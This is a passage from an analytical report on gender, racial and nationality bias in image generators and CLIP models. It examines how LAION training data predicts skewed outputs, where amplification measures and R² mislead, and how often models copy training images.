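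For nationality, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [dev], a generator from Black Forest Labs. Only the first is known to have learned from LAION. They define a stereotype score as

score = max(0, share in the pictures − share in reality).

A negative difference counts as zero, because too few men among doctors would be a bias but not the familiar stereotype.

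| Nationality and feature | Reference | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, man | 50% | 98% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69% | 38.2% |
| Indian, man | 51% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 31.6% |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

Scores are generally lower for the newer models, with large exceptions such as Iranian turbans in Stable Diffusion 3. Adding a nationality to the prompt can also undo an improvement. In Stable Diffusion 3's images, 78% of doctors were male, down from 93% in version 2, but 98% of Indian doctors and 100% of Iranian doctors were male. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers had balanced the data for "doctor", which would not help with every combination of words.

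The team tracked several images through denoising. In one FLUX.1 image of an Iranian person, age and beard formed within the first three steps and gender at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. Such features form early, when the model has little to work from except noise and the prompt.

Commercial image generators can be biased in opposite directions, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which compares 3,200 images that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced from four neutral prompts. There is no public confirmation that either model was trained on LAION data.

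The widest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined the attractiveness of faces produced by 27 generators released from 2022 to 2026, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sex terms and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. Three automated measures of attractiveness scored the 51,300 faces. On average, faces from prompts for White people scored highest and those from prompts for Nigerians lowest.

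The measures themselves might favour White faces, so the team also scored photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations in the generated pictures and 0.23 in the photographs. The gaps were 0.74 and 0.38 on the second measure, and 0.17 and 0.03 on the third. Bias in the measures explains only part of the gap in the generated pictures, unless that bias differs between generated faces and photographs. The 27 generators include early versions of Stable Diffusion, but most of the others have no established link to LAION.

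### One set of pictures, different verdicts

In Gupta and Brown's audit, the model version that most often showed scientists as women did so in 18 of 100 images. The 95% margin of error for that share is about 7.5 percentage points.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Largest or smallest plausible gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US physicists | 20% | 2 points | at most 9.5 | fair |
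| All US scientists | 48% | 30 points | at least 22.5 | biased |
| Equal shares | 50% | 32 points | at least 24.5 | biased |

The figure for all scientists is the natural choice because the prompt was for a scientist. However, it includes psychologists, about 75% of whom are women, and many people may not picture a psychologist when they hear the word "scientist".

Equal shares can be an absurd reference for measuring bias. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that an unbiased generator would then put turbans on half of all Iranians. Yet they use 50% as the reference for Mexicans wearing sombreros, which cannot be a real statistic and looks like a placeholder. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore scores zero on this stereotype, even though it puts sombreros on 17.6% of the Mexicans it depicts.

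The measured skew also depends on where the labour statistics used for comparison come from. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and generators that include GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. In typically male jobs, the share of men in the pictures was 11.9 percentage points higher than in one set of labour statistics and 8.5 points higher than in global figures. Google trained the original Imagen partly on LAION-400M, but there is no public confirmation that Imagen 4 or GPT Image 1 was trained on it.

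### Errors from the labelling software

DeepFace labeled many more of the same LAION faces as male than FairFace did, which raises doubts about Gupta and Brown's figures. DeepFace's LAION result would be explained if, hypothetically, it labeled 98% of men and 68% of women correctly. Correcting for those rates would lower the overall share of men in Gupta and Brown's images from 76.4% to (0.764 − 0.32) / (0.98 − 0.32) = 67%. In the historically female jobs, the share would fall from 57.6% to 39%, so men would no longer be the majority.

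Gupta and Brown checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With the invented error rates, they would agree on at least 48 only about 6% of the time, so the real error rates are probably lower. But 50 pictures are too few to be sure, and other audits give cause for concern. Gupta and Brown found women in 8 to 20% of the pictures of cleaners, while in *Stable Bias* the captions for cleaners mentioned women about 20 percentage points more often than expected from US statistics.

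Measurements of change over time can also vary with the tool used. Alvero and colleagues found with automated measures that the gap in attractiveness between Midjourney's faces and photographs shrank by more than half from version 6 to version 8. In ratings of a selection of the faces by 550 people, the gap instead grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

Some labelling tools were also trained on LAION data. Dehdashtian and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and one of the models in *Stable Bias* was trained partly on LAION-400M. If LAION links turbans with Iranians, both the image generator and the tool that labels its images may have learned that link.

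### Between the training data and the picture

A skew in a model's images may not come from its training pictures, even if the skew is measured perfectly. *Stable Bias* found that Stable Diffusion 2 produced fewer images of women at work than version 1.4. Stability AI's strict limit on p_unsafe may have removed many harmless pictures of women from the training data, and Luccioni and colleagues mention OpenAI's finding that filtering explicit content increased bias in DALL·E 2. But version 2 also used a new text encoder, which could explain the drop equally well.

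*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares gender-neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. All three models show the same gender pattern despite their different encoders, and the paper concludes that the bias starts in the text vectors. The similarity alone does not establish this, because the models also learned from overlapping LAION data, which could produce the same pattern with any encoder.

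Later training also affects the diversity of the images. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 more generators, all adapted from Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their images varied.

Auditors of closed systems may not know what prompt the model received. OpenAI said in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make the people in DALL·E 2's images more diverse, and many observers suspected that the technique secretly added words to prompts. Bianchi and colleagues found a range of skin tones in DALL·E's images of workers, but Luccioni and colleagues, who used OpenAI's programming interface, found DALL·E the least diverse of the three generators they tested. They also could not be sure that they were testing the same model from one day to the next.

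Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that changing the guidance scale, which the user can set, can by itself change the demographic mix, so an audit's findings at 7.5 may not hold at other values. The wording of the prompt could matter as much, but its effect is easy to overestimate. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men varied between the five phrasings with a standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 points, depending on the version. With only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points if the true share were 80%.

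To find out how much of a skew comes from LAION, researchers need to measure it in both the training data and the output. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which examines the gender of lawyers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, does not estimate the skew in the training data, because the captions in LAION-5B differ too much from the prompts that people type.

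## Statistical comparisons of the dataset with model output

If most of the LAION images captioned with a word show women, Stable Diffusion will usually generate a woman when prompted with that word. Researchers have tested this for thousands of words and found that the share of women in the data predicts the share in the output fairly well. It is harder to tell whether the model also exaggerates the skew, because prompts are worded differently from website captions. Other researchers have found generated images that copy particular training images. These copies are rare, but they are the clearest evidence that something in the output came from LAION.

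### Thousands of words for people

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M by perceived gender, which let them compare the dataset with models. They took the words for the comparison from two published lists. One has 3,488 roles and kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and the other has 405 words in nine groups, such as appearance and health care. After the team removed words missing from WordNet, a standard dictionary database, 3,710 were left.

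The test of Stable Diffusion had four steps:

1. For each word, the team collected every LAION-400M caption that contained it. They kept the captions whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the percentage that showed women.
2. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the dataset. This left 2,261 words from the longer list and 356 from the shorter one.
3. They generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and another 100 with version 1.4, using the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. For all 3,710 words and both versions, this makes 742,000 pictures. A picture counted only if it showed exactly one person whom a vision-language model labelled male or female, and the team made up to 500 attempts per word to get enough of them.
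4. They plotted the share of women in the output against the share in the data, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line.

The correlation was 0.80 for both versions. R², which measures how closely the points follow the line, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. LAION-400M predicts the output of version 1.4 almost equally well, even though that version was trained for another 740,000 steps on images chosen for their aesthetic quality. The later training therefore seems to have barely changed which words the model treats as male or female.

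The team also tested 12 CLIP models. CLIP does not draw anything, so they measured how much closer a word's vector lies to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.25 to pictures of women and 0.23 to pictures of men, and the standard deviation were 0.02, d would be 1. A negative d means the word is, on average, more similar to pictures of men.

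For the CLIP model shown in detail, R² was 0.71 on test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 on pictures from two outside collections. The other models showed similar trends. The fit was weaker for the shorter word list, probably because it includes adjectives that often describe things other than people.

The same test for race was inconclusive, because too few captions with these words accompany pictures of people who are not White. If a word appears in 100 captions and 7% of the pictures show Black people, that share is based on only seven pictures and is too uncertain to use for prediction. Most other groups are smaller still. Some individual cases are consistent with a link, such as the crime captions in LAION-400M and early Stable Diffusion's pictures of terrorists, but no one has shown across many words that racial skews in the data predict those in the output.

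### What an R² of 0.64 means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the data can linearly explain 60 to 70% of the gender bias in these models. It would be easy to read this as saying that 60 to 70% of the skew in a typical picture comes from LAION. But R² is about differences between words. It is defined as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the share of women in the output for one word, ŷ the share that the line predicts for it, and ȳ the average over all words. If every point is on the line, R² is 1. If the line predicts no better than the average does, R² is 0.

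The table shows four imaginary generators that learned from the same invented data. The numbers are shares of women.

| Occupation | Training data | Exact copy | Exaggeration | Half as many women | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Lawyer | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Journalist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Teacher | 70% | 70% | 75% | 35% | 100% |
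| Nurse | 90% | 90% | 100% | 45% | 75% |
| R² | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

For the scattered generator, the best-fit line predicts an output share equal to the share in the training data. The squared errors add up to 15² + 30² + 0² + 30² + 15² = 2,250, and the squared distances of the output shares from their average of 50% add up to 6,250, so R² is 1 − 2,250 / 6,250 = 0.64.

The first three generators differ greatly, but all have an R² of 1 because their points lie on a straight line. One removes every female pilot and every male nurse. Another draws mostly men in all five jobs, even nursing. R² can therefore be high despite strong amplification or the general tilt towards men that Luccioni and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations. Detecting either requires checking the slope and height of the line or comparing the shares directly.

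An R² below 1 does not show amplification either. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to less direct effects of the data or to amplification by the models. For example, "nurse" may often share a caption with other words that are themselves linked to gender, and the team left such indirect effects for later work. But some of the variation must be measurement error, so R² would probably be higher with perfect measurements. If a rare word has only 40 usable pictures in the data, its share of women has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The share among the 100 generated pictures has its own margin of error of up to 10 points.

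Some methodological choices could also raise R². Any model can easily depict the right gender for words that specify it, such as "grandmother", so a list with many of these words would give a better fit than a list of occupations alone. The vision-language model that labelled the generated people was also one of the three whose outputs trained the classifier for LAION-400M. If it tends to label anyone wearing a helmet as male, the male share for "firefighter" will be too high in both the dataset and the generated images, which will inflate the agreement between them.

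### The apparent exaggeration of job stereotypes

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared these with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. From both sets, they kept only pictures with a single face that CLIP could label male or female with at least 90% confidence. The training images came from the English part of LAION-5B, rather than from LAION-400M as a proxy.

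They measured amplification in percentage points as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the data are women and 10% of those in the output are, A is 40 − 25 = 15. By this measure, the exaggerating and the scattered generator in the invented table both amplify by 6 points on average, although one has an R² of 1 and the other 0.64.

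The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. The engineer figures look like a clear case of a model making a stereotype worse.

Seshadri and colleagues then found that, on average, 59.5% of the captions revealed the person's gender, for instance through a word like "female" or a first name, whereas the prompts never did. Captions also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women gave the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

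This has a large effect. Suppose 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. Captions would omit gender for 32% of the women (6.4) and 70% of the men (56). Women would then be 6.4 / 62.4, or about 10%, of the mechanics with gender-neutral captions. A model that reproduced this share exactly would draw 10% women for the prompt "a mechanic", and a simple comparison with the 20% among all the mechanics would show amplification of 10 percentage points.

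Women were 40% of the engineers in dataset pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10% in the rest. They were also 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures.

Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. Many training captions containing "president" refer to the heads of companies, sports teams or local associations, while Stable Diffusion usually generated images of a head of state. To correct for this, the team used a language model to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt.

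| Training captions used for the comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only captions without gender information | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender information | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About a third of the original figure for version 1.4 remains after both corrections, but the amount varies by prompt. It is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone, which could be due to chance, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone. The prompt can even change which gender is the majority in an occupation. Most attorneys were men in a "portrait photo" but women when shown "at work".

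In another test, the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure is low partly because many captions specified a gender, which the generated images matched 98.41% of the time. Captions without gender information are a fairer test, and for them average amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but too large to be due to chance alone.

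### What remains of the amplification

The corrections explain most of the extra skew, but they don't make the output more balanced. Someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a model whose training pictures of engineers were 25% women. There is little amplification if the term means that the output is more skewed than comparable training examples, but a lot if it means that women are rarer in the output than among all the engineers in the training data. Seshadri and colleagues use the narrower meaning, which is better for finding the cause because it draws attention to how people write captions. They suggest that developers rewrite captions to resemble the prompts people type.

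Their average can also hide a tilt towards one gender. If a generator drew ten points fewer women in every job, A would be +10 for jobs in which most people are men and −10 for jobs in which most are women, and these could cancel out. The team also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the data and the output. The average is therefore a poor test for the general tilt towards men reported in *Stable Bias*. In the test with training captions as prompts, though, most occupations had nearly the same share of women in the data and the output, so any general tilt there would be small.

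The uncorrected figures are still cited. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the drop from 25% to 10% female engineers as its example of amplification. Rahman and colleagues also write that the skew is generally larger in generated images than in the training data. That is true of the simple comparison, but readers could easily conclude that the model adds most of the difference.

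### A comparison based on pictures

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) also compared LAION-5B with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but used CLIP instead of a caption search to find training pictures. It found 1.83 million pictures, covering about 150 occupations, that matched the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by an occupation. The study labelled gender with FairFace and treated differences of up to four points as no change.

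| Skew in the output compared with LAION-5B | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Stronger | 56% |
| About the same | 22% |
| Weaker | 22% |

In LAION-5B, 86 of the occupations leaned male and 64 leaned female. In both groups, the median occupation was further from an even split in the model output than in the dataset, but individual occupations varied a lot. Coaches were about equally skewed in the dataset and the output, designers were less skewed in the output, and teachers were almost balanced in the dataset but not in the output. Aides leaned toward one gender in the dataset and the other in the output.

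If the differences were only random, stronger and weaker skews should be about equally common, at least for jobs that are not close to balance. The result of 56% against 22% therefore suggests some real amplification, but the problem that Seshadri and colleagues described also applies to this comparison. A picture of a woman captioned "female engineer" counts towards the engineers in LAION-5B because the search ignored the caption. During training, however, the model learned from that picture what "female engineer" looks like, and perhaps less about a plain "engineer".

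The search method may also have caused an error in the opposite direction. If CLIP scores men as better matches for "engineer", the search will find more of the male engineers and the data will look more skewed than it is, which would hide some amplification. Friedrich and colleagues were aware of this and set a low threshold for a match, so that the search would include people who do not fit the stereotype. It is hard to say which error is larger, but someone could find out by removing the pictures whose captions mention gender from their set of 1.83 million and counting again.

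### Why data and output might agree

A model's output could correlate with LAION even if the model learned the pattern elsewhere. For Stable Diffusion 1, the obvious other source is OpenAI's text encoder, whose private training data probably also links nurses with women.

Friedrich and colleagues found gender associations in OpenAI's CLIP. Its vectors for pictures of men were closer to those for science, engineering and careers, and its vectors for pictures of women were closer to those for the arts, caregiving and family. The effect sizes were moderate, at around 0.6, but rose to between 0.99 and 1.57 when the pictures showed White men and Black women. The test covered only CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder. The text encoder probably has similar associations, because OpenAI trained the two to produce similar vectors for matching pictures and captions.

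The CLIP models in Girrbach and colleagues' study were trained only on LAION-400M, so whatever they associate with "nurse" must come from that dataset. The data can therefore produce such a pattern without OpenAI's encoder. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on LAION data and also uses OpenAI's encoder, so the correlation can't show how much each contributes.

*Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's CLIP models with CLIP models trained on LAION. Larger OpenAI models had less gender skew than smaller ones, while larger LAION-trained models had more gender and racial skew. The training method was the same, so the difference probably comes from the data.

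The use of LAION-400M as a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training data is a less serious problem. A poor stand-in would normally weaken the correlation, so the actual training data might predict the output even better. The substitution could still distort the slope or any overall skew toward women or men, for instance if selecting attractive pictures for the training data raised the share of women in every occupation.

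The most serious alternative explanation is that LAION-400M and the model's real sources both reflect the same web and the society behind it. Most nurses are women, so almost any large collection of photographs will show mostly female nurses and will predict what Stable Diffusion draws. One could test this with the labels that Girrbach and colleagues also produced for Google's CC12M, which is not among the datasets listed for Stable Diffusion. If the shares in CC12M predicted the output as well as those in LAION-400M, the good fit would be little evidence of an effect specific to LAION. The evidence would be much stronger if LAION-400M predicted the output clearly better, especially for words on which the two collections differ.

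In *BiasIG*, the models drew White people more often for favourable descriptions and marginalised groups more often for unfavourable ones. *BiasIG* argues that a shortage of pictures of a group in the training data does not explain this pattern, because the group should then be about equally rare whatever the prompt. Associations between groups and words in the data could explain it. The argument is about training data in general rather than LAION.

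### Generated copies of training images

When an image generator produces a near-identical copy of a training photograph, the result is much harder to explain by anything other than the training data. Details such as the creases of a particular sofa can't come from society at large, or from a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of numbers.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated 9,000 pictures from LAION captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used copy-detection software to compare them with training images. About 170, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, a level at which the team saw a lot of copying. Some reproduced a whole scene, and others only an object or a background. One phrase common in advertisements for wall art produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

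The true rate of copying for prompts taken from the dataset's captions was probably higher, because the team could search only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data. But these captions may trigger copying more often than ordinary prompts do. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a much stricter standard, counting only near-identical copies of whole images. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 350,000 training images with the most duplicates and generated 175 million pictures. Using their distance measure, they found near-copies of 94 training images. After checking by eye, they reported a total of 109, although they say they added 13, which would make 107. Either way, the model reproduced about one in 3,200 of the images tested.

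The 1.88% rate is the share of generated pictures that resemble some training image, at least in part, while the 0.03% rate is the share of selected training images that the model could reproduce almost exactly. Because they measure different things, the two rates do not contradict each other.

Of the copied images, 58% had a recognisable person as their main subject, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. These figures exclude new pictures of known people, which can also be a problem for the person shown. For example, when prompted for Barack Obama, the model generated a picture that was clearly of him but did not copy any one photograph.

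Both rates are too low for copying to explain the demographic skews, nearly all of which must come from pictures that are not copies. If 1.88% of pictures are copies and every copy shows a man, copying raises the share of men by less than two percentage points.

### Duplicates and captions

Models would copy training images less often if LAION contained each image only once, because they train more on repeated images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites a finding that almost a third of LAION-2B is near-duplicates, and reports about 500 million exactly identical files.

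Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because they looked for copies of heavily duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues did not select images this way, and their closest matches had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. The average fell to 3.1 when they included weaker matches, so most pictures that merely resemble a training image do so for reasons other than duplication.

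This is reassuring for most private photographs, since a family snapshot usually appears once or twice. Nasr and colleagues also tried to recover 10,000 images that were unusual for the dataset, because models tend to memorize outliers, and recovered none. The true rate for such images is therefore probably below about 3 in 10,000. However, the team puts the training set at 160 million images, and the same rate there would allow for up to 48,000 recoverable images. Private pictures that many websites have copied are at greater risk, as are widely copied images of abuse. This supports Thiel's concern about repeated copies of a victim's picture, though these studies did not test it.

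Google's Imagen, which was trained partly on LAION-400M, seems to memorize more of its training images than Stable Diffusion does. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in Imagen's training data, which they call a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. That comparison is weak because the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of most duplicated images, to ones with fewer copies. Their recovery of 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once, is better evidence. They think Imagen memorizes more because it is a larger model that was trained for longer on less data.

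Stability AI removed duplicate images from the training data before it trained Stable Diffusion 2. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined how much this reduced copying, using about 50 pictures that each had at least 250 near-identical copies in a subset of LAION. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced some of these pictures, while version 2.1 reproduced almost none.

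Version 2.1 still copied training images. The team gave it 100,000 prompts written by real users and compared the results with about 400 million training images. Around 1,200 of the generated images, or 1.2%, had a similarity score above 0.5. Some were false matches caused by plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the data and must have missed other copies. One user had asked for a flower made of fire, and the model produced something close to an existing picture of orchids. The 1.2% rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.88%, because the prompts, the model version and the number of images searched all differ.

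Copying depended on captions as well as duplicates. Version 1.4 reproduced a heavily duplicated picture only if its copies also had similar captions. To test this, the team trained version 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images, some of them repeated. Copying increased when they repeated a picture with the same caption, but additional repeats reduced it when each had a different caption. They suggest that the model can retrieve a picture from a specific caption, and that varied captions make the picture harder to retrieve. Rewriting captions could therefore reduce copying, if the new captions vary, as well as the mismatch that makes engineers male when their gender is not stated.

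Copies can also hint at what a model was trained on when its training data is secret. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten images that Midjourney's version 6 appears to have memorised, all of which have captions in LAION-5B. This fits the suspicion that Midjourney was trained on LAION-5B. But many of the ten show well-known celebrities, whose pictures are common on the web, so Midjourney could have collected them without LAION.

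All of these counts are minimums, since a model may have memorised images that nobody thought to look for. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier searches depended on outside help, such as known captions or access to the training images. For a closed model, only the developers can directly compare its output with the training images.

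## Experiments that change the data or the settings

The share of women in LAION's captioned pictures predicts the share in Stable Diffusion's output, but this correlation doesn't establish causation. The ideal experiment would be to train two image generators on versions of LAION-5B that differ in one respect, then count the people in their pictures. Training a large generator is expensive, so researchers have mostly compared existing models, trained small ones, or changed the settings of a finished one.

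| What changed | What the researchers tested | Source of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for explicit and violent images | image generators | OpenAI's private data |
| Size of the dataset | CLIP models that label photographs | LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en |
| Gender balance and associations | expression classifiers | collections of faces |
| Guidance scale, number of steps | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | LAION-5B |
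| Guidance scale, number of steps | small image generators | coloured digits, portraits |
| Fairness training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-5B |

### Removing explicit images

The experiment closest to the ideal used OpenAI's private data rather than LAION's. While preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on what was left after classifiers had removed violent and sexual images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but also fewer images of women for some prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly images of men, and the filtered one almost only images of men.

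The filter had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same explanations. OpenAI had also set the filter to err toward removing too much. The filter discarded about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

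The change in the captions looks too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would now make up 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 48% of the uses of the two words. Either the filter removed a far larger share of the women in business scenes than in the dataset as a whole, or something in the generation process exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI published no counts of the generated pictures, so outsiders cannot tell which.

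To undo the damage, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer:

1. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset.
2. It gave each remaining image the weight P(unfiltered) / P(filtered). An image with a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered set got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
3. It trained the filtered model further and multiplied each image's error by its weight, which has much the same effect as showing the image four times.

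After OpenAI used weights to correct for the filter, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. With the weights included, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. This is good evidence that the filter had caused the extra skew. The correction did not address the skew already present in the unfiltered data.

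In a similar experiment on duplicates, OpenAI trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one after removing near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the images. An earlier model had reproduced a few hundred training images when given 50,000 training captions as prompts. The model trained without duplicates reproduced none, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures. This supports the view that duplicates also cause much of the copying in Stable Diffusion.

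### The stricter filter of Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI's strict p_unsafe limit for Stable Diffusion 2.0 may also have reduced the share of women in generated images, because LAION's detector wrongly flags women far more often than men. In Luccioni and colleagues' audit, the share of women in images of people at work was about five percentage points lower for version 2 than for version 1.4, but version 2's new text encoder and aesthetic cut-off could also explain the drop.

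Versions 2.0 and 2.1 would make a better comparison. Stability AI built 2.1 by training 2.0 further with a looser filter, and both versions use the same kind of encoder. If the strict filter had removed many women, 2.1 should draw more of them than 2.0 does. Gupta and Brown found almost the same share of men in version 2.1 as in 1.5. Because they did not test 2.0, this could mean either that the looser filter partly restored the share of women or that the strict filter never had much effect. Running the same prompts through 2.0 and 2.1 would help, though any difference might still come from the extra training rather than the filter.

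### Two billion pairs instead of 400 million

Several studies have compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B-en. These models label images rather than generate them.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested the models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people all have neutral expressions and wear the same grey T-shirt, so differences in expression or clothing cannot affect the result. For each face, a model had to choose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

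The table shows the percentage of men labelled "criminal" by models trained on the smaller and the larger dataset. ViT-L/14 has almost three times as many parameters as either of the other two designs.

| Men | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

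Training on more data made the smaller models much less likely to label these men as criminals, but it made the larger model much more likely to do so. The paper's abstract gives the increase for Black men as 65%, but the increase was 65 percentage points, which is more than a sixfold rise.

Even that rise is hard to interpret. For Black men, the larger model's use of "criminal" rose by 63 points on a slightly different measure, while "suspicious person" fell by 65. One insult mostly replaced the other, as it also did for Latino and White men. For White women, "human being" fell by 56 points, the largest fall of any group, and the two insults together rose by 55. If "criminal" and "suspicious person" are counted together, the additional data appears to have harmed White women most.

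Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse the results. They also could not control how long each model trained. The models' published names suggest that those trained on the larger dataset processed more than 30 billion examples in total, compared with about 13 billion for the others, so the models differed in training length as well as dataset size.

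All three designs, trained on either dataset, labelled Black men "criminal" more often than other men, and Black women more often than other women, whether more data helped or hurt. LAION-2B-en has a somewhat higher rate of hateful captions than LAION-400M, but that alone can't explain why the smaller models improved.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Birhane and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-400M gave people offensive labels slightly less often than CLIP, which OpenAI trained on private data.

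*Data Matters Most* repeats the comparison with other photographs and other labels. It uses about 11,000 face portraits, balanced by race and gender, and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes. The labels concern crime, warmth towards others ("communion") and competence or drive ("agency"). The paper measures skew as the relative gap between two groups:

skew = (p_A − p_B) / p_B,

where p_A is the higher of the two shares that received a label. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.5.

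The paper's results table does not support its conclusion that the larger LAION dataset made every measure worse. The table allows 24 comparisons, across two model sizes, two sets of photographs, three kinds of label, and skews for both gender and race. With the larger dataset, the skew rose in 14 of them and fell in 10. For crime labels alone, it rose in six of eight. In one of the two exceptions, the larger model's gender skew on the everyday scenes fell sharply, from 3.10 to 1.24.

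These ratios are also unstable when few people receive a label. At both dataset sizes, ViT-L/14 gave a crime label to only 3% of the face portraits. That is about 330 portraits across seven racial groups, so a few dozen different answers could change the skew a lot. In the 2024 study, the same design rarely chose "criminal" when trained on the smaller dataset, but chose it for most Black, Latino and White men when trained on the larger one. The large increase therefore seems to depend on the choice of labels and photographs.

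The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of replacing OpenAI's data with LAION-400M. The abstract reports less gender skew and more racial skew, but a later section describes the LAION models as systematically more gender-biased. For crime labels, the table mostly supports the later section. Gender skew was higher with LAION data in three of four comparisons, and racial skew was lower in three of four. Girrbach and colleagues summarise the result the same way.

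Larger surveys cover more models but control fewer variables. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, analysed 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and concluded that the training data predicts bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied snap judgements made from faces, such as who seems trustworthy. The larger a model's training dataset, the more closely its pattern of judgements resembled that of humans. Wolfe and colleagues also found such biases in versions of Stable Diffusion that use CLIP as a text encoder. This is a reason to take the CLIP results seriously when studying generators, though a model that labels photographs badly will not necessarily draw people with the same skew.

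### Equal numbers or equal associations

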